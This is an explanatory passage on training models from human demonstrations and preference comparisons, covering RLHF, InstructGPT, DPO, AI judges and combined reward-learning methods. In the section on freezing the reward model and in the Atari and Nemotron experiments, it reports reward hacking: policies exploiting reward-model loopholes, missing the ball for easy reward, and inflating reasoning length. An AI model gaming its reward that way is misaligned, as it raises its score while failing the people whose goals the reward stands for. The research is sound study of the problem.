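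The earlier example also shows how a policy can do better than its demonstrators. A policy that matched the references perfectly would write A 60 per cent of the time, while one trained on comparisons with β = 0.5 writes A 86 per cent of the time. If the trained policy samples a caption better than A, raters can rank that caption above everything in the dataset.

### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues tested whether this works with real people. They took tasks with a known score, hid the score from the learner, and used it only to measure the result. The policy trained on the current reward model while people compared pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour and the reward model was continually refitted to their answers. The researchers fitted the model on the assumption that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which limits the effect of a careless answer.

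On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons per task came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the policies improved substantially on most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but the Q*bert policy never got past the first level. Contractors averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for an Atari run.

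They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated raters who followed the true score, but the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless, repetitive rallies. The early comparisons had captured only part of the true reward. This supports the argument that raters should see the model's own mistakes, and suggests that they need to keep seeing them as the model changes.

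A separate test replaced the comparisons with absolute scores. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

### Summaries that beat the references

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text on a larger scale. Their dataset contained 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote the post. They first trained models on these summaries with SFT. Labellers then made 64,832 comparisons between summaries from various models and the original human ones. The researchers learned a reward from these comparisons and trained policies on it with a KL penalty.

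Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an SFT model ten times the size. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still, but it also wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of its lead over SFT. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the references about 65 per cent of the time after an adjustment for length. In a separate test, they gave full marks for overall quality to 45 per cent of this policy's summaries, 23 per cent of the references and 20 per cent of the summaries from an SFT model of the same size.

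The reward model favoured longer summaries, but it had also learned to respond to other qualities. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, and other labellers preferred it 84.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it misreported who did what, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2 per cent of the time. A reward model that can detect such errors should also be able to detect an invented detail, such as a bus stop.

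ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference summaries, was much worse at predicting labellers' preferences. It agreed with them about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the SFT models, but only about 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, on summaries from the policies trained on comparisons. Once a model writes better summaries than the references, similarity to the references no longer indicates which of its summaries is best.

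The headline result warrants caution for two reasons. Reddit users wrote the reference summaries for their own posts, so a policy could beat them without matching a careful writer. The comparison with SFT was also uneven, because labellers spent thousands of hours on comparisons, while paying for as many hours of writing good summaries would have been too expensive. The study shows that comparisons can improve a model beyond a given set of demonstrations, but it leaves open whether an hour of comparing is more useful than an hour of careful writing.

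### InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to general instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict web text but often did not do what users asked. About 40 contractors produced the data for three steps:

1. They wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers used these for SFT.
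2. They ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 comparisons, so this gave far more comparisons than prompts. The researchers fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to them.
3. The SFT model trained to raise this reward on 31,000 further prompts, with a KL penalty and no new human labels.

The resulting model, InstructGPT, had 175 billion parameters in its largest version. Labellers preferred that version's outputs to those of an SFT model of the same size 73.4 per cent of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The training labellers agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time, so they would not be expected to prefer even a clearly better model in every comparison. The extra training took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for the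 original training of GPT-3. SFT took 4.9.

This is the most direct early test of RLHF against SFT, but InstructGPT was trained on more human data than the SFT model because it used comparisons as well as demonstrations. The test shows that comparisons add something that SFT on 13,000 prompts had not. More demonstrations would not necessarily have closed the gap, because their content matters too. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The resulting models beat the SFT model less than 30 per cent of the time, partly because most tasks in those collections have easily checked answers, while most customers wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

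### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is complicated to run. It needs a separate reward model, and the policy has to generate new text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid both, which they called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). They started from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with its scaling constant Z(x) written out:

π(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

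Normally one knows the reward and wants the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, so computing it for real text is impractical. But it is the same for every output to a given input, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input. The Z(x) terms therefore cancel. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

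loss = −Σ log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π0(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π0(y_l|x)]).

The policy is the only unknown, so one can train it directly on the comparisons, much as in SFT. The policy itself defines a reward for each output, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the output's current probability to its probability when this training began.

The porch example confirms this. At β = 1, A's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, so its reward is ln 3. B's has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375, so its reward is ln 0.75. A's reward is therefore ln 4 above B's, exactly the gap that the raters' 80 per cent preference implied. C's reward is ln(0.025/0.3), which is ln 9 below B's.

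Each training step makes the winning output more likely and the losing output less likely. The size of the step depends on the weight σ(r_l − r_w), where r_w and r_l are the policy's own rewards for the winner and the loser. The weight starts at 0.5 for every pair. It approaches 1 when the rewards strongly favor the loser and 0 when they strongly favor the winner. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

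In the original experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. However, the summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues favoured a separate reward model. A possible drawback of DPO is that it usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody judges the new mistakes the policy makes as it changes. The Pong policy whose comparisons all came at the start had the same weakness.

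Both approaches remain in use. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as the current dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) starts from Bradley–Terry comparisons and DPO.

### Comparisons by AI models

The source of the comparisons has changed more. Several recent laboratory reports describe using people's comparisons to train an AI judge, which then makes the much larger number of comparisons needed to train the generative model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes the process in detail. The judge is a large language model that reads a conversation and two replies, and reasons about the replies' strengths and weaknesses. It then gives each reply a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to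 train the judge to match the scores in its preference data, which included synthetic safety examples and human votes from a public chatbot arena.

The policy then wrote 16 replies to each prompt. NVIDIA arranged the replies in a circle and compared each with its two neighbours, which took 16 judgements rather than the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each reply's score was the average from its two comparisons. The policy's reasoning soon became much longer, even though the judge saw only the final answers. NVIDIA added a bonus for replies that were short relative to others for the same prompt, and verbosity fell by 30 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

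Later reports vary this recipe. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes going back to comparing every pair to get a better training signal. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines RLHF with training on tasks that a program can check, such as competitive programming. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on the CompassMax-V3 model, a judge trained on preference data compares the policy's answer with a reference answer, where one exists. The policy gets a reward of 1 if its answer is at least as good and 0 if it is worse. The reference answer is a demonstration, but the policy only has to match its quality and does not have to resemble it.

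AI judges also help produce demonstrations. NVIDIA used best-of-N sampling to create the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It sampled several replies from another company's model, had a judge pick the best, and used those replies for SFT.

A judge that writes out its reasoning takes more compute to run than a reward model that returns one number. Whether the extra compute is worthwhile seems to depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that single-number reward models did better than these judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from scaling up to 70 billion, while the judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

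Training the judge on preferences helps too, at least at first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared trained and off-the-shelf judges, each with 4 billion parameters. When the judges gave verdicts without reasoning, the policy's quality peaked at 961 Elo points with the trained judge and 476 with the off-the-shelf one. When the judges reasoned first, the policy's quality peaked at 803 with the trained judge but later fell to 501, below the 542 reached with the off-the-shelf judge at the same step. The most accurate judge on a fixed test was not always the best one to train against.

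Comparisons can also help people say what they want. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses comparisons between responses during training to add criteria to a grading checklist. The new criteria can catch errors that the checklist's writers did not foresee. This method improved results by up to 8 percentage points over checklists written only by people in advance.

Some developers build preference pairs without judging each one. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses DPO on pairs built by *delta learning*, which assumes that the gap in quality between two outputs matters more than how good either one is. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses these pairs, in which the preferred output comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. According to *Olmo 3*, such pairs can improve a model even when SFT on the preferred outputs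 alone would not help or would make it worse.

The method is less dependable than that result suggests. DPO at first made Instella-MoE less accurate than it was after SFT, and worked only after the developers turned off two mechanisms that balance the load between parts of the network. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports consistently low performance when other pairs of models supplied the winning and losing responses for training a small Olmo model.

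## The case for using both

Raters can only compare outputs that the model writes. Suppose a starting model writes the specific caption A once in every 100 attempts. A would turn up in about 2 out of 100 random pairs of its captions, so raters would get few chances to choose it. After SFT on references that are 60 per cent A, it would turn up in 84 out of 100 pairs. Demonstrations also have limits, because they pass on their writers' mistakes and do not correct the model's own. Those who favour using both think each source makes up for the other's weaknesses, since demonstrations lead the model to produce good outputs more often and comparisons then refine the reward for such outputs.

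Comparisons also convey information slowly, since a choice between two outputs carries at most one bit. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that each rater provides only a few hundred bits per hour. They assume 750 judgements an hour, and a predictable answer carries less than a full bit. By contrast, a ten-word reference caption carries 30 bits if the captioning model typically has eight equally likely options for the next word, though many of those bits concern incidental wording.

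The standard recipe, SFT followed by RLHF, already uses both sources. In the formula π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), the demonstrations shape π0 and the comparisons shape r, a split that Wiliński and colleagues describe as typical. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that this recipe doesn't use the demonstrations to train the reward model. If comparisons are scarce, the reward will be poor, however many demonstrations the developer has.

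### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues ran the fullest early test, because they tried demonstrations alone, preferences alone, and both together. Like Christiano and colleagues, they hid the game's score from the learner and used it to measure the result. An expert game tester supplied three to nine recorded episodes of each game.

The policy learned through deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), in which a network estimates the total future reward of each action and an extra loss pushes the estimate for the expert's action above the others by a fixed margin. The demonstrations stay in the training data throughout. The reward model learned from preferences between pairs of 1.7-second clips, using the Bradley–Terry model. It received up to 6,800 labels per game, 500 of them at the start and the rest while the policy trained. Most labels came from a synthetic rater, a program that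 picked the clip with the higher game score.

The researchers compared four set-ups:

1. Imitation of the demonstrations, with no reward.
2. Comparisons alone.
3. Both, with the demonstrations training the policy and the comparisons training the reward model.
4. Both, plus automatic labels. A program paired clips from the early policy with random clips from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as the winner, so the demonstrations trained the reward model too.

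About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the combination to beat imitation in seven of the nine games. These are the approximate scores with all 6,800 synthetic labels, for the eight games where the paper describes the result of comparisons alone:

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons alone | Both, with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
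| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

Points are so rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye that an untrained policy almost never scores. Most pairs of clips therefore give a rater no reason to prefer one clip, and training on comparisons alone made no progress. Demonstrations got the policy to states where comparisons were informative. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

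The paper describes combining demonstrations with preference comparisons as superhuman in two games, Pong and Enduro. That standard was easy to meet, since the expert lost at Pong by an average of eight points. Comparisons alone also did as well as the combination or better in both games. On Q*bert and Montezuma's Revenge, the combination beat comparisons alone but scored far below the expert.

Enduro also shows how demonstrations can hurt performance. The expert played it poorly, and the imitation loss kept pulling the policy back towards that play. In Breakout, a strong player tunnels through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The expert never did this, and automatic labels that preferred the expert's clips lowered the score. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the imitation loss during training. This helped in Enduro but made results worse in games that depended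 on demonstrations, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

In Private Eye, adding comparisons to the demonstrations made the policy much worse than plain imitation, unless the reward model was also trained on the automatic labels. This supports Li and colleagues' objection to learning the reward without demonstrations.

Feedback from human raters gave worse results than feedback from the synthetic rater in three games and better results only in Beamrider. The human raters mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. They also tried to teach the policy how to play. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no such penalty, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring, so the policy could sometimes earn more reward by missing the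 ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward models from their best runs, stopped updating them, and trained new policies from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the learned reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. Raising the learned reward without improving what people wanted, or while making it worse, is called *reward hacking*.

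One cause of reward hacking was that the reward models matched the true score better over long stretches of play than over short ones, so a policy could exploit slightly mistimed rewards. When labelling continued during training, raters saw each exploit soon after it became common and marked it down. Performance sometimes dipped temporarily, but the researchers found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

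RLHF for language models often resembles the frozen case. InstructGPT, for example, trained with no new human labels, though it used a KL penalty, which Ibarz and colleagues' new policies lacked. Their result is therefore a reason to keep collecting comparisons, but it does not show how quickly a language model with a KL penalty would go wrong without them.

### Demonstrations first, then well-chosen questions

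Robotics has a stronger reason to economise on human data, because steering a robot arm by keyboard is slow and difficult. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, proposed a method called DemPref. It assumes, like Abbeel and Ng's, that the reward of a movement ξ is a weighted sum of known features, w·Φ(ξ). It starts with every weight vector of length at most 1 equally likely. The demonstrations then change these probabilities to

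P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(c · w·ΣΦ(ξ)),

where the sum runs over the demonstrations and the constant c is larger for a more reliable demonstrator. Weights that give the demonstrations a high reward become more likely. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements, chosen to narrow down the weights, and updates the probabilities after each answer.

In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and 10 preference questions gave as accurate a reward as a larger number of questions alone: 30 for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. On the arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three were worse than one, though still better than none. The extra demonstrations led the method to assign more probability to reward weights that were further from the true ones.

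Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and IRL, with five demonstrations. Significantly more of them thought the DemPref robot did the task better. The reward learned by IRL often put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the robot did not reach for the goal at all when the obstacle was closer than in training. However, the participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained about the 45 seconds it took to generate each question.

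Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, improved the choice of questions. An earlier rule looked for questions whose answers the robot could not predict, and by that rule a choice between two identical movements is as good as any. The new rule maximises

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)],

where H is entropy in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's own. Suppose a passenger is equally likely to want a car to merge at 20 or 30 miles per hour. Asking the passenger to choose between those speeds gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, if people pick the speed they want 90 per cent of the time. Asking about 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because the passenger can only guess. The robot stops asking when the best remaining question costs more of the person's time than its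 information is worth.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that, under their model of demonstrators, collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whether it comes before or after the questions, but a robot that has already seen it can choose better questions. The same reasoning supports doing SFT before collecting comparisons of a language model's outputs, although developers seldom choose those comparisons one at a time.

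### One reward for both kinds of data

Li and colleagues brought the combination to language models. Their method fits a single reward model to both sources by maximising

w₁ · (log-likelihood of the demonstrations) + (log-likelihood of the comparisons),

where w₁ is a number that weights the demonstrations. The likelihood of a demonstration is its probability under the policy that is optimal for the current reward, as in Zeng and colleagues' method. Each update therefore raises the reward of demonstrations and of winning outputs, and lowers the reward of losing outputs and of the policy's own samples. The policy then trains on the new reward, and the two steps alternate.

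The joint method and the standard recipe give different results for the porch photograph if 60 of 100 references are A and 40 are B, and A beats B in 80 of 100 comparisons. SFT gives A odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. RLHF with β = 1 multiplies these by the odds from the comparisons, 80 to 20, which gives 6, so the policy outputs A 86 per cent of the time. When every item has equal weight and there are only two possible outputs, the joint method pools the counts and gives A a probability of (60 + 80)/200, or 70 per cent.

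Pooling demonstrations and comparisons helps when one source is small. Li and colleagues give an example in which two outputs are equally good, 100 demonstrations are split evenly between them, and 10 comparisons happen to split six to four. Standard RLHF produces the output that won six comparisons 60 per cent of the time, while the joint method produces it 51 per cent of the time. But pooling assumes that how often people write an output and how often they prefer it measure the same thing. Comparisons were attractive partly because they separate quality from frequency. If raters strongly prefer A but annotators write B out of haste, the joint method moves the policy back towards B. A developer who distrusts ten comparisons can also raise β, which keeps the policy closer to the SFT model.

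In the smaller experiments, Li and colleagues trained a policy with 1 billion parameters on a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. A separate reward model scored the results on an arbitrary scale.

| Data | DPO | RLHF | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 0.46 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1.19 |

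The joint method's lead over RLHF was larger when there were fewer comparisons, as the argument implies. However, the demonstrations were replies that raters had already chosen over others in the same dataset, so the experiment does not show what ordinary human writing would add.

A larger experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. Average accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics was 63.2 per cent with DPO and 64.8 per cent with the joint method. Adding the SFT loss to DPO raised accuracy to 64.3 per cent, so most of this small gain did not require a jointly trained reward. None of the six benchmarks tests open-ended writing.

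Tests of the reward models themselves give more direct evidence. On RewardBench, average accuracy was 71.2 per cent after training on comparisons alone and 72.6 per cent after training on both. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 69.2 to 76.8 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 95.1 to 94.4. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* still presented these figures in 2026 as evidence for combining the sources. Captions and poems are closer to chat than to mathematics, so the figures show no benefit for them. The results on safety questions suggest that comparisons can fill a gap in demonstrations. The joint reward model scored 64 per cent and Zeng and colleagues' demonstration-only model scored 49 per cent, though the two papers' training set-ups may differ in other ways.

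In Li and colleagues' simulated robot experiments, demonstrations made up for a weakness in the preference data. All the comparisons were between poor and middling movements, and the demonstrations were better than either. Such comparisons may give a learner little information about good movements. RLHF failed to improve on a policy cloned from the demonstrations, while the joint method did much better.

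### The same budget, split or spent on one source

Most of these experiments add a second source to the first, so the combination also has more data. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, came closer to a fair test. Their method, LEOPARD, turns all the feedback into rankings. Good demonstrations rank above everything the policy does, failed demonstrations rank below it, and each comparison is a ranking of two clips. For each item, the reward model maximises

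exp(R(item)) / [exp(R(item)) + Σ exp(R(other))],

where the sum runs over the items ranked below it. With only two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers first gave LEOPARD a set amount of demonstrations or preferences alone, then half that amount of each. They used four simulated tasks: making two different robots walk (Half Cheetah and Ant), crossing a grid while avoiding a cliff, and landing a spacecraft. The table gives average true rewards over 16 runs, with standard errors.

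| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 4,960 ± 574 | 5,020 ± 555 | 5,650 ± 386 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 ± 2 | 580 ± 199 | 670 ± 116 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 ± 20 | −34 ± 26 | −140 ± 50 |
| Ant | 1,510 ± 491 | 3,000 ± 390 | 2,630 ± 322 |

The mixture had a higher average than comparisons alone on every task. It scored higher than demonstrations alone on two tasks and lower on two, and both leads are within the margin of error. Mixing therefore looks like a safe choice when a developer does not know which source will work, but the table shows little evidence that a mixture beats the better source. The demonstrations were unusually good because they came from policies trained on the true reward. Adding failed demonstrations to good ones helped in Cliff Walking but hurt performance badly in Half Cheetah and Ant.

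The method of combining the sources mattered more. Given the same split budget, LEOPARD far outperformed a two-stage method that fitted a reward to the demonstrations and then adjusted it with comparisons. On the Ant task, LEOPARD averaged 2,630 and the best two-stage version averaged −766. On every task, the two-stage method also did worse than its first stage alone did with the full set of demonstrations. Brown and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in stages may lose what it learned from the demonstrations.

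### From games and robots to text

In the Atari experiments, demonstrations helped most by taking the policy to parts of the game it would not have found by itself. Those policies had to learn everything from scratch, even how to interpret the screen. A language model has already learned to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, so it can usually write an acceptable caption within a few attempts. Demonstrations should therefore help less with captions than they did with Montezuma's Revenge. They probably help more with tasks where the model rarely produces what people want, such as writing a poem in a demanding form.

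DemPref's efficiency depends on a handful of known features and a probability for every possible set of weights. A language model's reward model is a large neural network, so nobody can track those probabilities exactly. The underlying advice to ask people about outputs that differ in a way they can judge still applies.

Ranking demonstrations above the policy's outputs works only while the demonstrations are better. The Atari game Breakout may be the best guide to how this can go wrong with text. Labellers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' model to the human references about two-thirds of the time, so automatically ranking the reference higher would usually have been wrong.

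Ibarz and colleagues limited this danger by applying automatic labels only to clips from the early policy. LEOPARD and the method of Li and colleagues continue to favour demonstrations over the policy's outputs throughout training. This lowers the reward for exploits that look unlike the demonstrations, even before anyone has labelled them. But it can also lower the reward for improvements on the demonstrations, unless there are enough comparisons to outweigh the effect. A safer way to use references late in training is to include them among the outputs that raters compare, as Stiennon and colleagues did, so that a reference wins only when a person prefers it.

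## What demonstrations and comparisons each reveal about a reward

If a person who writes a caption is choosing it over every other possible caption, the demonstration amounts to a comparison with a huge number of alternatives. Demonstrations and comparisons would then contain the same kind of information, and a developer could choose between them based on cost. If the writer isn't making that choice, the two may lead to different rewards, no matter how much data the developer collects.

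### A single model of choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both kinds of data as choices from a set of options. In their model, a person choosing from a set C picks caption y with probability

P(y) = exp(k · r(x, y)) / Σ exp(k · r(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over the options in C. The number k measures how reliably the person picks good options. At k = 0 the choice is random, and at very high k the person almost always picks the best. In a comparison, C contains the two captions on the screen, and with k = 1 the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, C contains every caption the person could have written.

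The formula also covers other behaviour. Someone who edits a caption has chosen the edited version over the original, and someone who switches off a robot has chosen to have it stay still rather than do whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with a maximum-entropy argument, which assumes we know only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best option.

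For any two captions in C, the sum cancels and leaves

log[P(A)/P(B)] = k · (r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

This holds whether P(A) and P(B) are shares of the references or shares of the votes in a comparison. If k is known, either source therefore determines the gaps between rewards. Any constant added to every caption's reward for a given photograph remains unknown, but only the gaps matter for training.

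A single demonstration can still reveal more about a reward than a single comparison. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing 25-by-25 grids of coloured squares, with a reward that depended on three unknown weights. A demonstration ruled out all weights under which some other path would have been better, while a comparison ruled out only those under which the rejected path would have been better. Demonstrations were very informative at first but soon stopped helping, whereas comparisons narrowed down the weights more slowly but eventually gave a more precise estimate. A learner that could ask for either made smaller errors than one with only demonstrations and needed fewer questions than one with only comparisons. However, the simulated demonstrators always took the best path, and human annotators are less reliable.

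### Do people write captions this way?

The porch photograph shows how the model can be wrong. The raters' comparisons gave rewards of 3.58 for A (specific), 2.20 for B (vague) and 0 for C (wrong). If annotators wrote according to these rewards with k = 1, the references would be 78 per cent A, 20 per cent B and 2 per cent C. The references in the example are 60 per cent A, 40 per cent B and no C.

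Even if people choose less reliably when they write than when they judge, no single value of k fits the references. A k of 0.29 would explain the split of 60 to 40, but it would also make the false caption 17 per cent of the references. The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. People seldom write falsehoods about a photograph in front of them, but they often settle for a vague caption because it is quick to write or because captions usually sound like that.

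How often people write a caption also depends on how many ways there are to say the same thing. Suppose 60 per cent of the references are specific captions, spread evenly over 30 wordings, and 40 per cent are vague captions, spread evenly over four. Each specific wording then makes up 2 per cent of the references and each vague wording 10 per cent. At k = 1, the formula would give every vague wording a reward 1.61 higher than every specific one, although most annotators wrote specific captions. The number of wordings does not affect a rater who compares one specific caption with one vague one.

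One remedy is to measure the references against a starting model that also splits its probability among wordings. Zeng and colleagues' method does this by assuming that people write text with probability proportional to π0 · exp(r), but the result then depends on the starting model. With the porch example's usual π0, the specific caption scores 1.32 above the vague one, close to the 1.39 that the comparisons imply. With a starting model that gives the three captions probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the same references put the vague caption 1.20 above the specific one. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may assume the wrong options because nobody observes the ones a demonstrator considered, whereas in a comparison the options are on the screen.

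Captioning datasets typically have about five references per photograph, too few to estimate how often people would write each caption. A caption that one annotator in ten would write has a 59 per cent chance of not appearing among the five, and its absence looks the same as that of a false caption. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from many photographs at once, but it still has to distinguish true captions that are missing by chance from false ones.

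References also contain few bad captions, so they reveal little about how bad an error is. Annotators would write neither "Two children wait at a bus stop" nor "Two horses wait at a bus stop", so the references don't show that the second is worse. Raters can compare the two directly, but if they all agree, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows. The data then show which caption is worse but not by how much.

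### What unlimited data could settle

A developer could estimate these frequencies better with more data, but some questions would remain open. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) still describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as ill-posed because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, but it is a problem mainly for methods that assume the demonstrator always makes a best choice. Under Jeon and colleagues' formula, a zero reward predicts that people write all captions equally often, which any real set of references contradicts. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) likewise finds that the ambiguity can be resolved when the demonstrator's objective includes a bonus for randomness.

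A second kind of ambiguity concerns rewards for individual tokens. *Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is 5 for the text "Two children" and zero for every other text. The token that completes "Two children" then gets 5 extra points, and the next token loses 5. Every caption's total stays the same, so the best policy does too. Human data on whole captions therefore cannot determine how to divide the reward among tokens, and a learned reward for each token is partly arbitrary.

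*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what several kinds of data would reveal about a reward if the data were unlimited. Its results reduce to the following for whole captions of one photograph when k is known.

| Data | What it reveals | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| demonstrations by someone who always writes a best caption | which captions are best | how the others rank |
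| demonstrations by someone who follows the formula | all gaps between rewards | a constant |
| comparisons by someone who never errs | the order of all captions | the sizes of the gaps |
| comparisons by someone who follows the formula | all gaps between rewards | a constant |

People who sometimes choose the worse of two captions reveal more about the reward than people who never do, because the rate at which they choose it shows how close the two captions' rewards are. The order of the rewards is enough to find the single best caption, but a policy trained with a KL penalty writes a mixture of captions that depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

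Skalse and colleagues caution that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the errors. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Under that assumption, the same votes on the porch captions put A 1.61 above B instead of 1.39, and B 2.83 above C instead of 2.20, so the order of the captions is much more certain than the distances between them.

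Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity if each can resolve an ambiguity that the other leaves, but they find that most sources have similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same. When demonstrations and comparisons of captions both follow the formula, they leave the same constant unknown. If combining them helps, as it did in several of the earlier experiments, it is probably because real datasets are small and people do not follow the formula.

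### Preferences and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's reward. It divides a person into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Suppose an annotator keeps writing vague captions. She may want short captions and write what she wants, want detailed ones but be in a hurry, or have no preference and write from habit. Any reward fits her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, so watching her write more captions would not show which reward she has.

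Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether the simplest explanation of behaviour is the right one, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any other, including one that combines a reward of zero with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. They also show that reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner barely changes the explanation's length. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes an annotator who wants good captions from one who wants bad captions and always fails to write them.

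The paper also argues, without proof, that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones because it has to describe many separate biases. Critics reply that this argument proves too much, since it would also imply that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions. They add that the true explanation may be complex and still be the simplest one that fits. This is a fair reply to the argument about complexity, but it does not resolve the near-tie between a reward and its opposite.

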